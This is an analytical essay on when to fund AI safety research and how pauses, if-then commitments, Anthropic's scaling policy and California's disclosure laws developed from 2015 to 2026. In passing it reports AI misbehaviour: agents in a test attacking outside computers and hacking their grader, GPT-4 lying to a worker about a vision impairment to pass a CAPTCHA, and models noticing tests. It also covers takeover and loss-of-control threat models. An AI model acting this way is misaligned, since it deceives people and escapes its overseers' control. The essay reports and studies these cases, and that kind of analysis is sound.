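Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at Baidu, said in a February 2015 interview, published in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, that he didn't work on "preventing AI from turning evil" for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He said it might become a real problem in hundreds or thousands of years, but he didn't know how to work on it productively now. Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, reported that Ng made the same comparison a year later.

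Ng's claim about productivity matters more than his claim about dates. If early research is unproductive, starting late does no harm and easily passes the 47% threshold in the earlier funding example. Ng based his view on translation programs, which had read far more text than any person could and still translated worse, so he expected human-level AI to need very different algorithms. That was a fair inference from the systems of 2015, but it didn't justify guessing that human-level AI was centuries away. The claim that nobody knew what to work on stopped being tenable after sixteen months, when a group of machine-learning researchers published a list of problems.

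In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky replied to people who wanted to start safety research later. He began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley let smoke into a room where groups of three students were filling in a questionnaire. Five of the eight groups did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. A student alone reacted 75% of the time, but one sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reacted only 10% of the time. A fire alarm helps because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody feels foolish for leaving.

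Yudkowsky predicted that nothing short of a working AGI would do this for AI, because people could dispute every earlier sign. Even inventors misjudge how close they are. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he ran one. People outside the leading project know less than its members, so their sense that AGI is far off is even weaker evidence.

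At a conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel of experts who were sure AGI was distant to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers: unloading a dishwasher without breaking anything, and scoring 80% or 90% on a test of interpreting ambiguous pronouns. He thought people who couldn't forecast two years ahead shouldn't be confident about the next ten.

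In the comments on *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, one reader defended the forecasters by comparing breakthroughs to rolling a 20-sided die until a 1 comes up. The roller always expects to need 20 more rolls, even just before the last one. If breakthroughs arrive this way, forecasters can say "twenty years" until the breakthrough happens without making a mistake. This strengthens Yudkowsky's practical advice, since even perfect forecasters would give no warning. Another reader suggested that people obey fire alarms because they practised fire drills at school, so researchers could agree beforehand on which advance would count as an alarm and practise the response.

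Yudkowsky's prediction was too absolute. ChatGPT was not AGI, but MIRI reported in January 2024 that developments including its release had made policymakers and the public much more willing to discuss extinction from AI. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had already signed a statement that ranked this risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Yudkowsky was right that people would keep disputing what the signs meant. The advice to start early was sound in either case, because later funding can't make up for lost years of research.

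### Theory for a machine nobody had designed

MIRI's history shows how badly early work can go. Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment. From 2013 it focused on agent foundations, a mathematical theory of what it means for something to have goals and make decisions, including when it is part of the world it is making decisions about.

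In 2017 MIRI moved most of its effort to a new programme, which sought a way to build advanced AI without relying on gradient descent, the method by which developers gradually adjust a neural network's parameters. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), its executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that the programme had "largely failed". He didn't know whether the execution, the difficulty of the problem or the underlying theory was to blame. MIRI gave up partly because progress seemed too slow given how soon AGI might arrive. It spent a little over $7.4 million on all its work in 2020. It had kept most of the programme's results private, so other researchers had little chance to build on them.

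Work on agent foundations continued, although people sometimes treat this episode as its failure. MIRI listed several new results in 2020, including infra-Bayesianism, a way of reasoning when the true explanation may not be among those under consideration. The simulated climate planner described earlier became more confident in a wrong answer in that situation. But in 2023 MIRI made policy and communication its priorities, over the objection of a staff member who thought research was its greater strength. In June 2024, MIRI announced that the agent foundations team would leave at the end of the month to work independently.

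Critics say the theory described a kind of AI that didn't arrive, one with a compact decision procedure that people could understand and separate from the system's knowledge of the world. In a language model, both are mixed together in one large network. In *Agent foundations*, Alex_Altair (2025) takes the other side. He regards agents as a real phenomenon that doesn't depend on what they are made of, so a good theory should apply to neural networks too. Altair concedes that researchers aren't yet sure which mathematical objects to study. That is a serious concession after more than a decade, because it leaves outsiders unable to tell whether the field is progressing slowly or not at all.

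Other defenders, with good reason, credit the theorists with identifying dangers that experimenters later looked for, such as models that behave well only to avoid correction. In 2020 Evan Hubinger of MIRI was mentoring a researcher who asked whether ordinary training could produce deceptive models. Hubinger now leads alignment science at Anthropic. The theory hasn't given developers a method they can use, but some of the theorists and their questions carried over to work on systems that nobody had designed when the theorists began. Ord had expected this, since trained people are easier to redirect than specific research.

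### Methods that carried over

In June 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They used a cleaning robot to illustrate five kinds of accident. The robot might knock over a vase because nobody had given it a reason not to, or cover up a mess instead of cleaning it. It might need more supervision than its owner has time for, try a dangerous experiment such as putting a wet mop in an electrical socket, or rely on habits that are unsafe in a new building.

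The second problem, now called reward hacking, arises whenever a system learns from a score that doesn't quite measure what people want. The researchers could describe it without knowing how the system would work inside, so their description fits the AI agents of 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a group of OpenAI's agents that attacked outside computers during a test and tried to hack the program grading them.

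A year after *Concrete Problems*, Paul Christiano, Jan Leike, Amodei and others at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They wanted to train systems to do things that people can recognise but can't easily write a score for. A simulated robot moved at random, and a person watched two short clips and picked the better one. The researchers then trained a second network to predict these choices, using the formula

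probability of preferring A to B = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B)),

where R is the total reward that the network assigns to a clip. If A's reward exceeds B's by 1, the formula predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time. The robot practised to increase its predicted reward, the person compared new clips, and the cycle repeated. After about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time, a simulated robot had learned to do a backflip.

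The method that taught a simulated robot to do backflips could also be applied to language, because it only requires a system that can learn from a reward and behaviour that people can compare. In 2019, OpenAI's researchers applied it to GPT-2, with people comparing pieces of text instead of clips of the robot. In 2022 they used it to train InstructGPT, and people preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. ChatGPT followed in November. The research took about five years to go from a simulated robot to products that millions of people used.

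This work carried over to language models because it relied on very few assumptions about the AI system. MIRI's 2017 programme needed developers to build AI in a new way, while Christiano and colleagues improved systems that developers were already training. Christiano's group could also test their method within days and drop whatever didn't work. A funder choosing early projects in 2016 could have asked whether each project needed a new kind of AI and how quickly its methods could be tested, without knowing anything about scaling laws.

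The success was limited, though, because training on preferences rewards answers that people approve of, and so helps only as far as people can tell good answers from bad ones. It doesn't solve another problem on the 2016 list, how to supervise a system that knows more than its supervisors. The method also made language models much easier to sell, which brought in more money for making them more capable. That lost some of the time early safety research had gained, though nobody has measured how much.

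### Compute promised and compute delivered

By 2023, safety researchers needed large models and the processors to run them. The economist Gan notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) that in July of that year OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured so far to aligning superintelligent AI over the next four years. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the new team for this work.

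Both resigned in May 2024. According to Fortune (2024), Leike said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". By August, Fortune had named eight more researchers who had left OpenAI, including John Schulman, a co-founder and one of the six people who wrote *Concrete Problems*. An earlier Fortune report, published after OpenAI had disbanded the team, cited unnamed people who said that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for processors and that the team never came close to using 20%.

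Even if OpenAI had kept its pledge, the promised compute would have become a smaller share of the company's total, because the pledge covered only 20% of the compute secured by mid-2023. If a company's compute doubles every six months, it has 16 times as much after two years, and 20% of the original amount is then little more than 1% of the total. OpenAI also published no figures that would let outsiders check whether it was keeping the pledge. A funder or government that wants an effective pledge of this kind would have to ask for a share of current compute and for regular figures.

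In May 2024, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called in *Science* for developers and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They cited an estimate that only 1% to 3% of AI papers concerned safety. Budget shares and paper counts are different measures, but the gap suggests that the field was far from the target.

Charitable funders had unspent money. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* cites a rough estimate that funding linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money, grew by 37% a year from 2015 to 2021 and reached about $46 billion. The analysis favoured increasing spending immediately. Funders who wait also risk losing their money, as happened when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founders held part of that $46 billion, collapsed in November 2022.

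### Whether a pause in 2023 would have helped

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, asked developers to pause the training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that this had made little sense. By then he was calling for developers to slow down, but he argued that nobody in 2023 could have used the extra time well. He said the models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way, so studying them to make later models safe was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He described the models of 2026 as "an almost endless gold mine of insight", and he thinks an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the danger.

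This is another case of the nearsightedness Ord described, and MIRI's 2017 programme is good evidence for it. But Amodei's own career is evidence against it. He helped to write *Concrete Problems* and to develop learning from preferences when the available systems were far weaker than GPT-4. In 2018, he and Danny Hernandez urged people to start work on safety immediately. Studying weak systems can teach researchers some things about stronger ones, just as biologists learned a great deal about human genes, though nothing about human psychology, by studying bacteria.

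Anthropic's interpretability team did something similar. In October 2023 it published a method for separating the concepts inside a tiny one-layer language model, and seven months later it applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's commercial models. GPT-4 was also more deceptive than Amodei suggests. In a staged test before its release in March 2023, it told a hired worker that it had a vision impairment to get the worker to solve a CAPTCHA.

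None of this proves that a pause would have helped much, because researchers did this work without one. A six-month pause would have added about a seventh to the time between the letter and Amodei's essay, and less if developers had stockpiled processors during it and caught up afterward. The extra months would mainly have helped with work that takes time regardless of which models exist, such as training people and running experiments that build on earlier ones. Amodei is probably right that a short pause in 2023 would have improved safety only a little, although he has an interest in saying so, since Anthropic spent that year building models.

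The argument about pauses should not be extended to research spending. Ng said in 2015 that the models of the day were too weak to teach us about dangerous ones, and people can keep saying this until dangerous models are close. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents could take over much of the internet's computing power. Learning from preferences took five years to reach products. If other methods take as long, developers will mostly have to rely on research begun by 2023.

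### AI systems as safety researchers

Safety research might need less lead time if AI does it, as OpenAI hopes it will. But AI also speeds up capabilities research. Amodei attributes the much faster progress since about the summer of 2026 mainly to AI's growing ability to build its successors, and worries that progress could outpace people's ability to understand and control the new systems. Waiting until AI can do safety research gains a funder time only if AI shortens that research by more than it brings the danger forward.

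People would also need to be able to trust the results. A model that isn't yet aligned might do the research badly or dishonestly, so somebody would have to check its work, which may be hard if the model knows more than they do. Researchers who had practised checking earlier models' work would have a considerable advantage.

### How much protection a month of research buys

All these disputes are partly about one unknown number, the productivity of safety research. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks what a regulator can promise without knowing it. His model covers the period between AI that fully automates programming and AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything, which takes 18 months at full speed. A company divides its compute among customers, research on capability and research on safety. The catastrophe is a permanent loss of human control, and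 its monthly hazard is

(h + k × pace) × e^−S.

Here h is the danger of running the current model and k is the danger of each step to a stronger one. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding 0.69 to it halves the hazard. If the hazards over the whole period add up to H, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^−H.

The regulator promises to keep the combined hazard from three leading companies below about 5% a month. It also promises that no new capability will arrive more than 12 months late, so that a rival country can't overtake. Running the final model without any safety knowledge would by itself produce 57 times the permitted hazard, so researchers have to halve the model's hazard almost six times. With all compute on safety and Gan's central value for productivity, this takes at least 17.2 months. The regulator has 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12 months of delay. If safety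 research is less than 57% as productive as the central value, no policy can keep both promises.

Gan's main policy is to "learn, then replay". The company puts all its compute into safety research for a year. Its compute doubles every six months, so it ends the year with four times as much. It can then repeat the original 18 months of capability research with 12.5% of its compute instead of 50%, and spend the rest on safety. This keeps both promises if productivity is at least 69% of the central value. At that level the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed and central productivity.

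Customers get nothing for 30 months and lose 13% of the value of five years' services. If the regulator could rule out productivity below the central value, a version with 7.5 months of learning would be enough, and customers would lose only 4.1%. Better measurement of what safety research achieves would therefore greatly reduce customers' losses.

The model can also test Amodei's view that research is worth more once stronger models exist. Gan varied the start date of a 12-month pause in which safety research takes over the compute normally used for capability research.

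| Productivity at the end, compared with the start | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to start | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | All | 0 | 15% |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 15% |
| Same | Half | 2.1 | 31% |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 27% |

Tripled productivity isn't enough to justify waiting, because early knowledge protects people from then on. Waiting is clearly better only if much of the early knowledge also becomes useless. The record before 2020 includes both knowledge that lasted and knowledge that didn't. Learning from preferences remained useful when developers changed the kind of AI they built, while MIRI's 2017 programme never produced anything comparable.

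In his paper on allocating compute, Gan asks which uses should give up compute for the extra safety research. If customers give up about a tenth of their services during the 18 months, mostly near the beginning, the risk falls from 75% to 51%. A starting risk of 25% falls to 14%. Capability research should also contribute if the company couldn't pass much of that compute on to customers afterwards. Gan finds that committing to a fixed share before knowing how well safety research works has little downside, unless the research also makes models more capable, as learning from preferences did.

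His formula also gives a rough estimate of what the earlier pledges could achieve. Half of the learning needs no compute, and the other half grows with the square root of safety's share of compute. Raising that share from 5% to 20% makes learning 1.5 times as fast, and raising it from 5% to a third makes learning 1.8 times as fast. Because the returns diminish quickly, even keeping the pledges would not have substituted for starting early.

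The inputs to these models are judgements rather than measurements. The 75% risk comes from the AI Futures Project. Gan cites other forecasters who put the risk of an AI takeover this century at 25%, and surveys in which the median AI researcher says 5% to 10%. The project also guesses that a strict safety regime would lower the risk from 75% to 40%. Gan set the central value for research productivity so that a year of delay would achieve the same reduction. At that value, a month of research removes 8.3% of all later danger.

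Modest errors in the central value for the productivity of safety research change the answer. If the research is a third less productive than that, "learn, then replay" can't fulfill both promises, and Gan doesn't know whether any other policy would. If safety research achieved nothing, guaranteeing minimum shares of compute for customers and safety would raise the risk by 5.4 percentage points, because the company would advance more slowly and spend longer running dangerous models.

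## Pauses, thresholds and laws that wait for evidence, 2023 to 2026

A pause gives safety researchers extra time only if developers stop. In March 2023 campaigners asked them to stop immediately, but the work continued. Companies and legislators turned to measures that would take effect when evidence of danger appeared.

### The six-month pause

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) appeared eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. It proposed a six-month pause on training any system more powerful than GPT-4. The pause had to be public and verifiable and include every major developer. The letter proposed that governments impose the pause if developers couldn't arrange it quickly. Developers could keep improving the models they already had.

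The letter argued that no one could understand, predict or reliably control the new systems, not even their creators. It said developers should therefore build powerful systems only once they were confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable. They should use the six months to write shared safety rules with outside experts, and systems that followed the rules should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". This is strong precaution of the Wingspread kind, because the developer has to prove safety. The letter cited human cloning as a technology that society had halted. It also quoted OpenAI's remark that the leading developers might at some point need to limit the growth of compute, and said that this point had come.

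More than 30,000 people eventually signed, but the proposal was too vague. Fortune (2023) noted that it didn't explain how anyone would verify a pause. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face, complained in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. The gap was serious because a limit on parameters would have missed a model like Chinchilla.

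Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, similarly complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023). In April, The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* reported his statement that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not "for some time". It was building other things on top of GPT-4, and he thought these raised safety issues that the letter had left out. OpenAI might therefore have complied with the letter for a while without changing its plans. Mollman's *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development* (2023) reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, would not commit to a pause either.

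Other critics thought the letter was about the wrong harms. It had cited a paper by Mitchell and several colleagues, who replied in DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* that the harms of AI were already happening and came from the people and companies using it. They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative working conditions.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, published on AI Snake Oil, that the letter treated AI like nuclear weapons, which are far harder to build. Language models were getting cheaper, many people knew how to make them, and a compressed version of LLaMA already ran on a 2020 laptop. They preferred product-safety rules for each application. Their point that AI is easier to build is a strong argument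 against trying to contain the technology permanently, but a weaker one against a six-month halt at the frontier, because in 2023 very few companies could train a model larger than GPT-4.

When the six months ended, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) reported that AI development was "still charging ahead". That September, Amazon announced it would invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic. Gizmodo's *Remember That Letter Calling for a Pause on AI* (2023) called the supposed pause "more like a firing gun". Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected it to stop the companies, which he thought were locked in a "race to the bottom".

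The letter was more successful at getting attention. Axios credited it with making it normal to express deep fears about AI, and its organisers could cite congressional hearings, a tougher draft of the European Union's AI law and a coming summit in Britain. Several companies also made safety promises to the US government, which the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) says they intended to keep until regulations covering much the same issues came into force. But Gary Marcus, who had signed the letter, pointed out in the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) that no new laws had passed. It is hard to tell how much of the change was due to the letter, because ChatGPT had already alarmed a lot of people.

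Even if every developer had agreed to the pause, its length was not tied to when evidence would arrive. Good tests might take two months or two years to develop, so a fixed six-month pause could be too long or too short. The option-value argument supports a delay that lasts until the evidence comes in, but the letter never specified what evidence would let training resume.

### Promises with a trigger

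Under an if-then commitment, a developer or regulator decides in advance which protections must be in place if a model has a certain dangerous capability. If the protections aren't ready, the developer delays releasing the model, or even stops developing it, until they are. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explains it in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024).

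In his main example, the trigger, which he calls a tripwire, is a model's ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon, such as a biological one. Once a model can do this, the developer may offer it only in ways that reliably prevent a determined person from getting such advice, and must store the weights where terrorists are very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that can't do both shouldn't keep the model. These requirements also rule out publishing the weights.

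People who disagree about whether or when a capability will arrive can accept the same commitment, because someone who expects it next year thinks the protections will come soon, while someone who thinks it will never arrive expects to pay for little more than testing. The commitment also gives a company a reason to start work early, since the protections have to be ready by the time a model has the capability.

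Finding out whether a model has reached the tripwire is the hard part. In the ideal experiment, which nobody can run, researchers would give novices money, equipment and time, let only some of them use the model, and count how many in each group produced the weapon. Researchers could instead ask the novices to make a harmless substitute that is about as difficult, but this is slow and expensive. Karnofsky also suggests having a human expert play a future model and advise novices by text message, which would show where novices most need help. Most tests in use in 2024 were much simpler, such as asking a model questions about biology and chemistry.

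Simple tests can clear a model but can't convict one. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model has reached the tripwire. Any model that has reached it will pass a biology exam, but so will 40% of models that haven't. If the model fails the exam, the developer can rule the danger out. If it passes, the chance that it is dangerous is

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 38%.

The developer can no longer call the model safe, but the model is still more likely to be harmless than dangerous. As models improve, harmless ones also pass the exam more often. Once they all pass, the exam no longer helps tell dangerous models from harmless ones, and the chance that a passing model is dangerous returns to 20%.

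Karnofsky's remedy is a buffer, so that the protections start when test results suggest the tripwire is near. This is a form of precaution, but it covers only dangers that someone has described in advance and can test for. Like robust decision making, it misses dangers that nobody has thought of.

A tripwire also helps only if people respect it when they reach it. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines promises somebody might have made in 2020, such as to pause AI development if models showed what looked like deceptive or misaligned behaviour. It argues that models have since shown such behaviour, or nearly, and that companies should act as though they had made the promise. Nobody made it, and "what looks like deceptive behaviour" is loose enough to cover the staged CAPTCHA test of GPT-4. But people get used to things that would have alarmed them a few years earlier, which is a good reason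 to write the trigger down beforehand.

### Anthropic's first threshold

According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. If a model reached a new level of capability before the matching protections were ready, Anthropic would pause. ASL-3 protections applied once a model could significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as a science degree, to make and use weapons of mass destruction.

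The promise always had an exception. Under the original policy, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, widened the exception so that Anthropic could lower its protections if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. In that case, Anthropic would also press the US government to regulate.

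The first real test came in 2025, with Claude Opus 4. In late February, Anthropic reported a "substantial probability" that its next model would need ASL-3 protections. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the company added them in May because it could not rule out that they were needed. The protections included programs that screen conversations for help with such weapons, and limits on how much data could leave the company's systems, which make the model's weights harder to steal.

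Karnofsky (2026) writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that more than nine months after Anthropic turned the protections on, and after a well-funded randomised trial, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, but couldn't make a good case that it was low either. He had joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on the policy.

The decision was still sound, because Anthropic could relax the screening later if the danger proved imaginary but could do nothing about a weapon already built. Karnofsky credits the policy with improving the model's defences, because the work needed cooperation from many departments with other priorities, and all of them knew that the company had made a public promise. He is less sure about the policy's effect on security, where he suspects that Anthropic concentrated on protecting the weights and neglected more ordinary weaknesses.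 He also doubts whether such strong defences on a few topics were worth the effort.

### Dropping the promise to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version that dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. It argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. The company acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

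Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, gives reasons based more on experience. The next thresholds would have required Anthropic to protect its model weights from major governments' spies. Its leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching these thresholds within two years, and he saw no way to have such security ready in time without slowing down drastically, perhaps for years. Because the goal was out of reach, the urgency that had driven the earlier work disappeared.

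He also felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models had not crossed the line, since finding otherwise could badly damage the company. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgments, but he didn't want its risk assessments to depend on resisting that pressure.

His third reason is what he calls the grey zone, the gap between being unable to show that a model is safe and being able to convince others that it is dangerous. In 2023, he and his collaborators had imagined that when a company crossed a single line, it would sound the alarm and governments would act. After May 2025, he expected companies to spend a long time in the gap, where a company that paused alone would seem to be raising a false alarm.

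The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep the ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors do. Security against the most capable attackers is now a recommendation for the whole industry. The company also has to publish a list of nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models. These reports cover some models that it uses only internally, and in them the company has to explain why it went ahead with the models.

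Williams and Freund, who study AI policy at the research organisation GovAI, disliked the change at first but came to accept most of it. They still think it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking a promise to pause would have caused a scandal, while publicly reporting high risk will not. They worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises and skip the reports. Anthropic also still sets its own goals and assesses its own progress, with independent review required only in narrow circumstances. But they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep.

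The argument about competitors is reasonable, but Anthropic could have raised it in September 2023, when it made the promise. Karnofsky says a voluntary pause was never a main aim, and accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving people the impression that it was. People who trusted the company more because of that impression have a fair complaint.

His argument about pressure also supports outside review. If a company has a strong motive to misjudge whether it has crossed a line, one solution is to remove the penalty for crossing it, and another is to let somebody else judge. Anthropic said that no well-established organisations existed for broad external review. Williams and Freund reply that a promise to work with such organisations would help create them.

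Karnofsky regards these policies as drafts, and had already argued in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024) that companies should develop risk management as they develop products, by releasing early versions and improving them. Anthropic had issued four more versions of the new policy by 8 July 2026. Frequent revision is a good way to improve a safety procedure, but it makes a policy a poor commitment, because the point of deciding in advance is to make it hard to decide differently once the stakes are high.

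### The evidence dilemma

Governments face the same grey zone, and they act more slowly. Their problem is Collingridge's dilemma with less time to respond, and the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 named it the evidence dilemma. If they act early on limited evidence, their measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary. If they wait for stronger evidence, a sudden leap in capability could leave society unprepared or make protection impossible.

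The strongest argument against waiting for evidence is in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025). The paper accepts that policy needs evidence, but points out that industries have often demanded more of it to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called the science of global warming "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". The paper puts these remarks beside a 2024 letter from members of Congress about an AI bill, blanks out the subjects, and asks readers to guess which is which.

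The comparison is clever but proves less than it seems to. Honest people also ask for evidence, and sometimes the feared danger doesn't exist. The tobacco and oil companies also had evidence and hid it. Bommasani and colleagues report that ExxonMobil's own projections of global warming were 63% to 83% accurate while the company publicly stressed uncertainty. In 2024, nobody was hiding evidence that AI had caused a catastrophe. This history therefore supports making companies disclose what they know more than it supports restricting what they build.

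Casper and colleagues recommend something close to this. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. For food, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, and a rule about nutrition labels is process regulation. Ignorance about a danger can justify postponing substantive rules, but it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because they produce the missing information with little burden.

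Companies won't necessarily produce the evidence unprompted. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns firms against writing down possible defects, since the documents could help people suing them. They list 15 goals for process rules, including registration of large models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. By their count, as of February 2025 the European Union had fully met nine and the United States had fully met one, by having an AI safety institute.

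Bommasani and colleagues make a different case for acting before harm appears. They argue that evidence includes predictions from models, simulations and comparable history. Nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do great damage. They also doubt that people will fix the problem after the first accident. In 1988 a student's program spread out of control and infected 5–10% of computers on the internet within a day. Researchers had been warning about weak security since the 1970s. The courts convicted the student, but most of the weaknesses stayed because too much depended on the existing design. This case counts against a wait-and-see policy, which assumes that visible harm leads to correction.

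Narayanan and Kapoor are the best-known defenders of the other side. In a 2024 book they argued that estimates of the risk from AGI are meaningless because no past data exist to calibrate them, so governments shouldn't take drastic steps based on them. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* they recommended resilience, which means improving society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source. They opposed limiting who may build or have powerful models, partly because this would concentrate AI in a few companies and create single points of failure.

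Resilience is useful in many futures, which is the merit Clark looked for in 2024. Patching software and screening orders for synthetic DNA, for example, also help against human attackers. The spread of hacking ability to open models in 2026 also supports their view that restriction wouldn't hold for long. But resilience takes time to build, and a temporary restriction can provide that time, as Anthropic's limits on Claude Mythos Preview were meant to do. Some losses would also leave nobody to recover, so the dispute still depends on whether such losses are plausible, and the data on that question are missing.

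These writers all want more evidence, but they disagree about what to do while it is still coming in. Casper and colleagues had criticised a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 others for demanding strong evidence before any far-reaching policy, and for not disclosing that five of them had ties to AI businesses. Bommasani was then a lead writer of the California report, which cites Casper and colleagues and also calls for rules that generate evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reduce uncertainty as well.

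### From SB 1047 to SB 53

In 2024 the legislature of California, home to most of the leading developers, passed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, and be able to shut the models down. The state could have sued developers that didn't comply. Several members of Congress objected that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties from advanced models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, saying that the approach had to be based on empirical evidence and science.

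Casper and colleagues' distinction applies here. The shortage of evidence was a fair objection to the parts of the bill that made developers liable for failing to prevent harms nobody had yet seen, but not to the parts that made them write and publish safety plans. By rejecting the whole bill over doubts about the liability rules, Newsom also delayed the safety-plan requirements.

He also commissioned the report that Bommasani and colleagues published in June 2025. It recommended more disclosure, outside testing, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting harmful incidents, but took no position on any bill. It also noted that, since the veto, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on one test, and models had shown they could often detect when they were being tested.

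Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report on new models before releasing them, tell the state about serious safety incidents, and send it regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. New York and Illinois passed laws with similar aims. SB 53 does not set a level of danger at which a company must stop, so in February 2026 Anthropic could drop its promise to pause.

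### Whether disclosure delivered

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei defended this sequence and called for the next step. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 people at Anthropic could see that dangerous models might come, but not what form the dangers would take or how to test for them. He argued that a detailed law would probably have missed the worst risks and created useless paperwork. Anthropic had seen this with its own policy, he said, where rules that turn out to matter little can take 95% of the effort. He therefore thinks disclosure was the right choice at the time, because it was a way to see the risks coming and collect evidence for better-aimed laws.

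He argued that "the risks are clearly here" now, citing Claude Mythos Preview as his chief evidence. He wants rules like those for aircraft. Independent experts would test every model above a certain amount of compute for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed. Williams and Freund had argued that if Anthropic couldn't be careful alone, it should push harder for rules that bind everyone, and this proposal does that. The proposal could be right even though it would also suit a company that already does much of this testing.

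A weakness in his account is that the disclosure laws were supposed to produce the evidence for binding rules, but the evidence he cites came from Anthropic, which voluntarily built and tested a model and announced the results. SB 53 had been in force for about three months and had little to do with it. The laws have given the public little information since then, because the incident reports and the summaries about internal models go to the state in confidence, and California doesn't have to publish its first overview of the incidents until 2027.

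It would be unfair to call the laws a failure on that record, because they require less forthcoming companies to publish documents that Anthropic published voluntarily, and they make it riskier to mislead the public about safety. But they arrived too late to do the job Amodei gives them. A disclosure law passed in 2023, when the White House was collecting voluntary promises, would have had more than two years to build up a record before Mythos.

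| Starting point | Response | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's warning about its next model, February 2025 | Stronger protections for Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | 3 months |
| Veto of SB 1047, September 2024 | The California report, June 2025 | 9 months |
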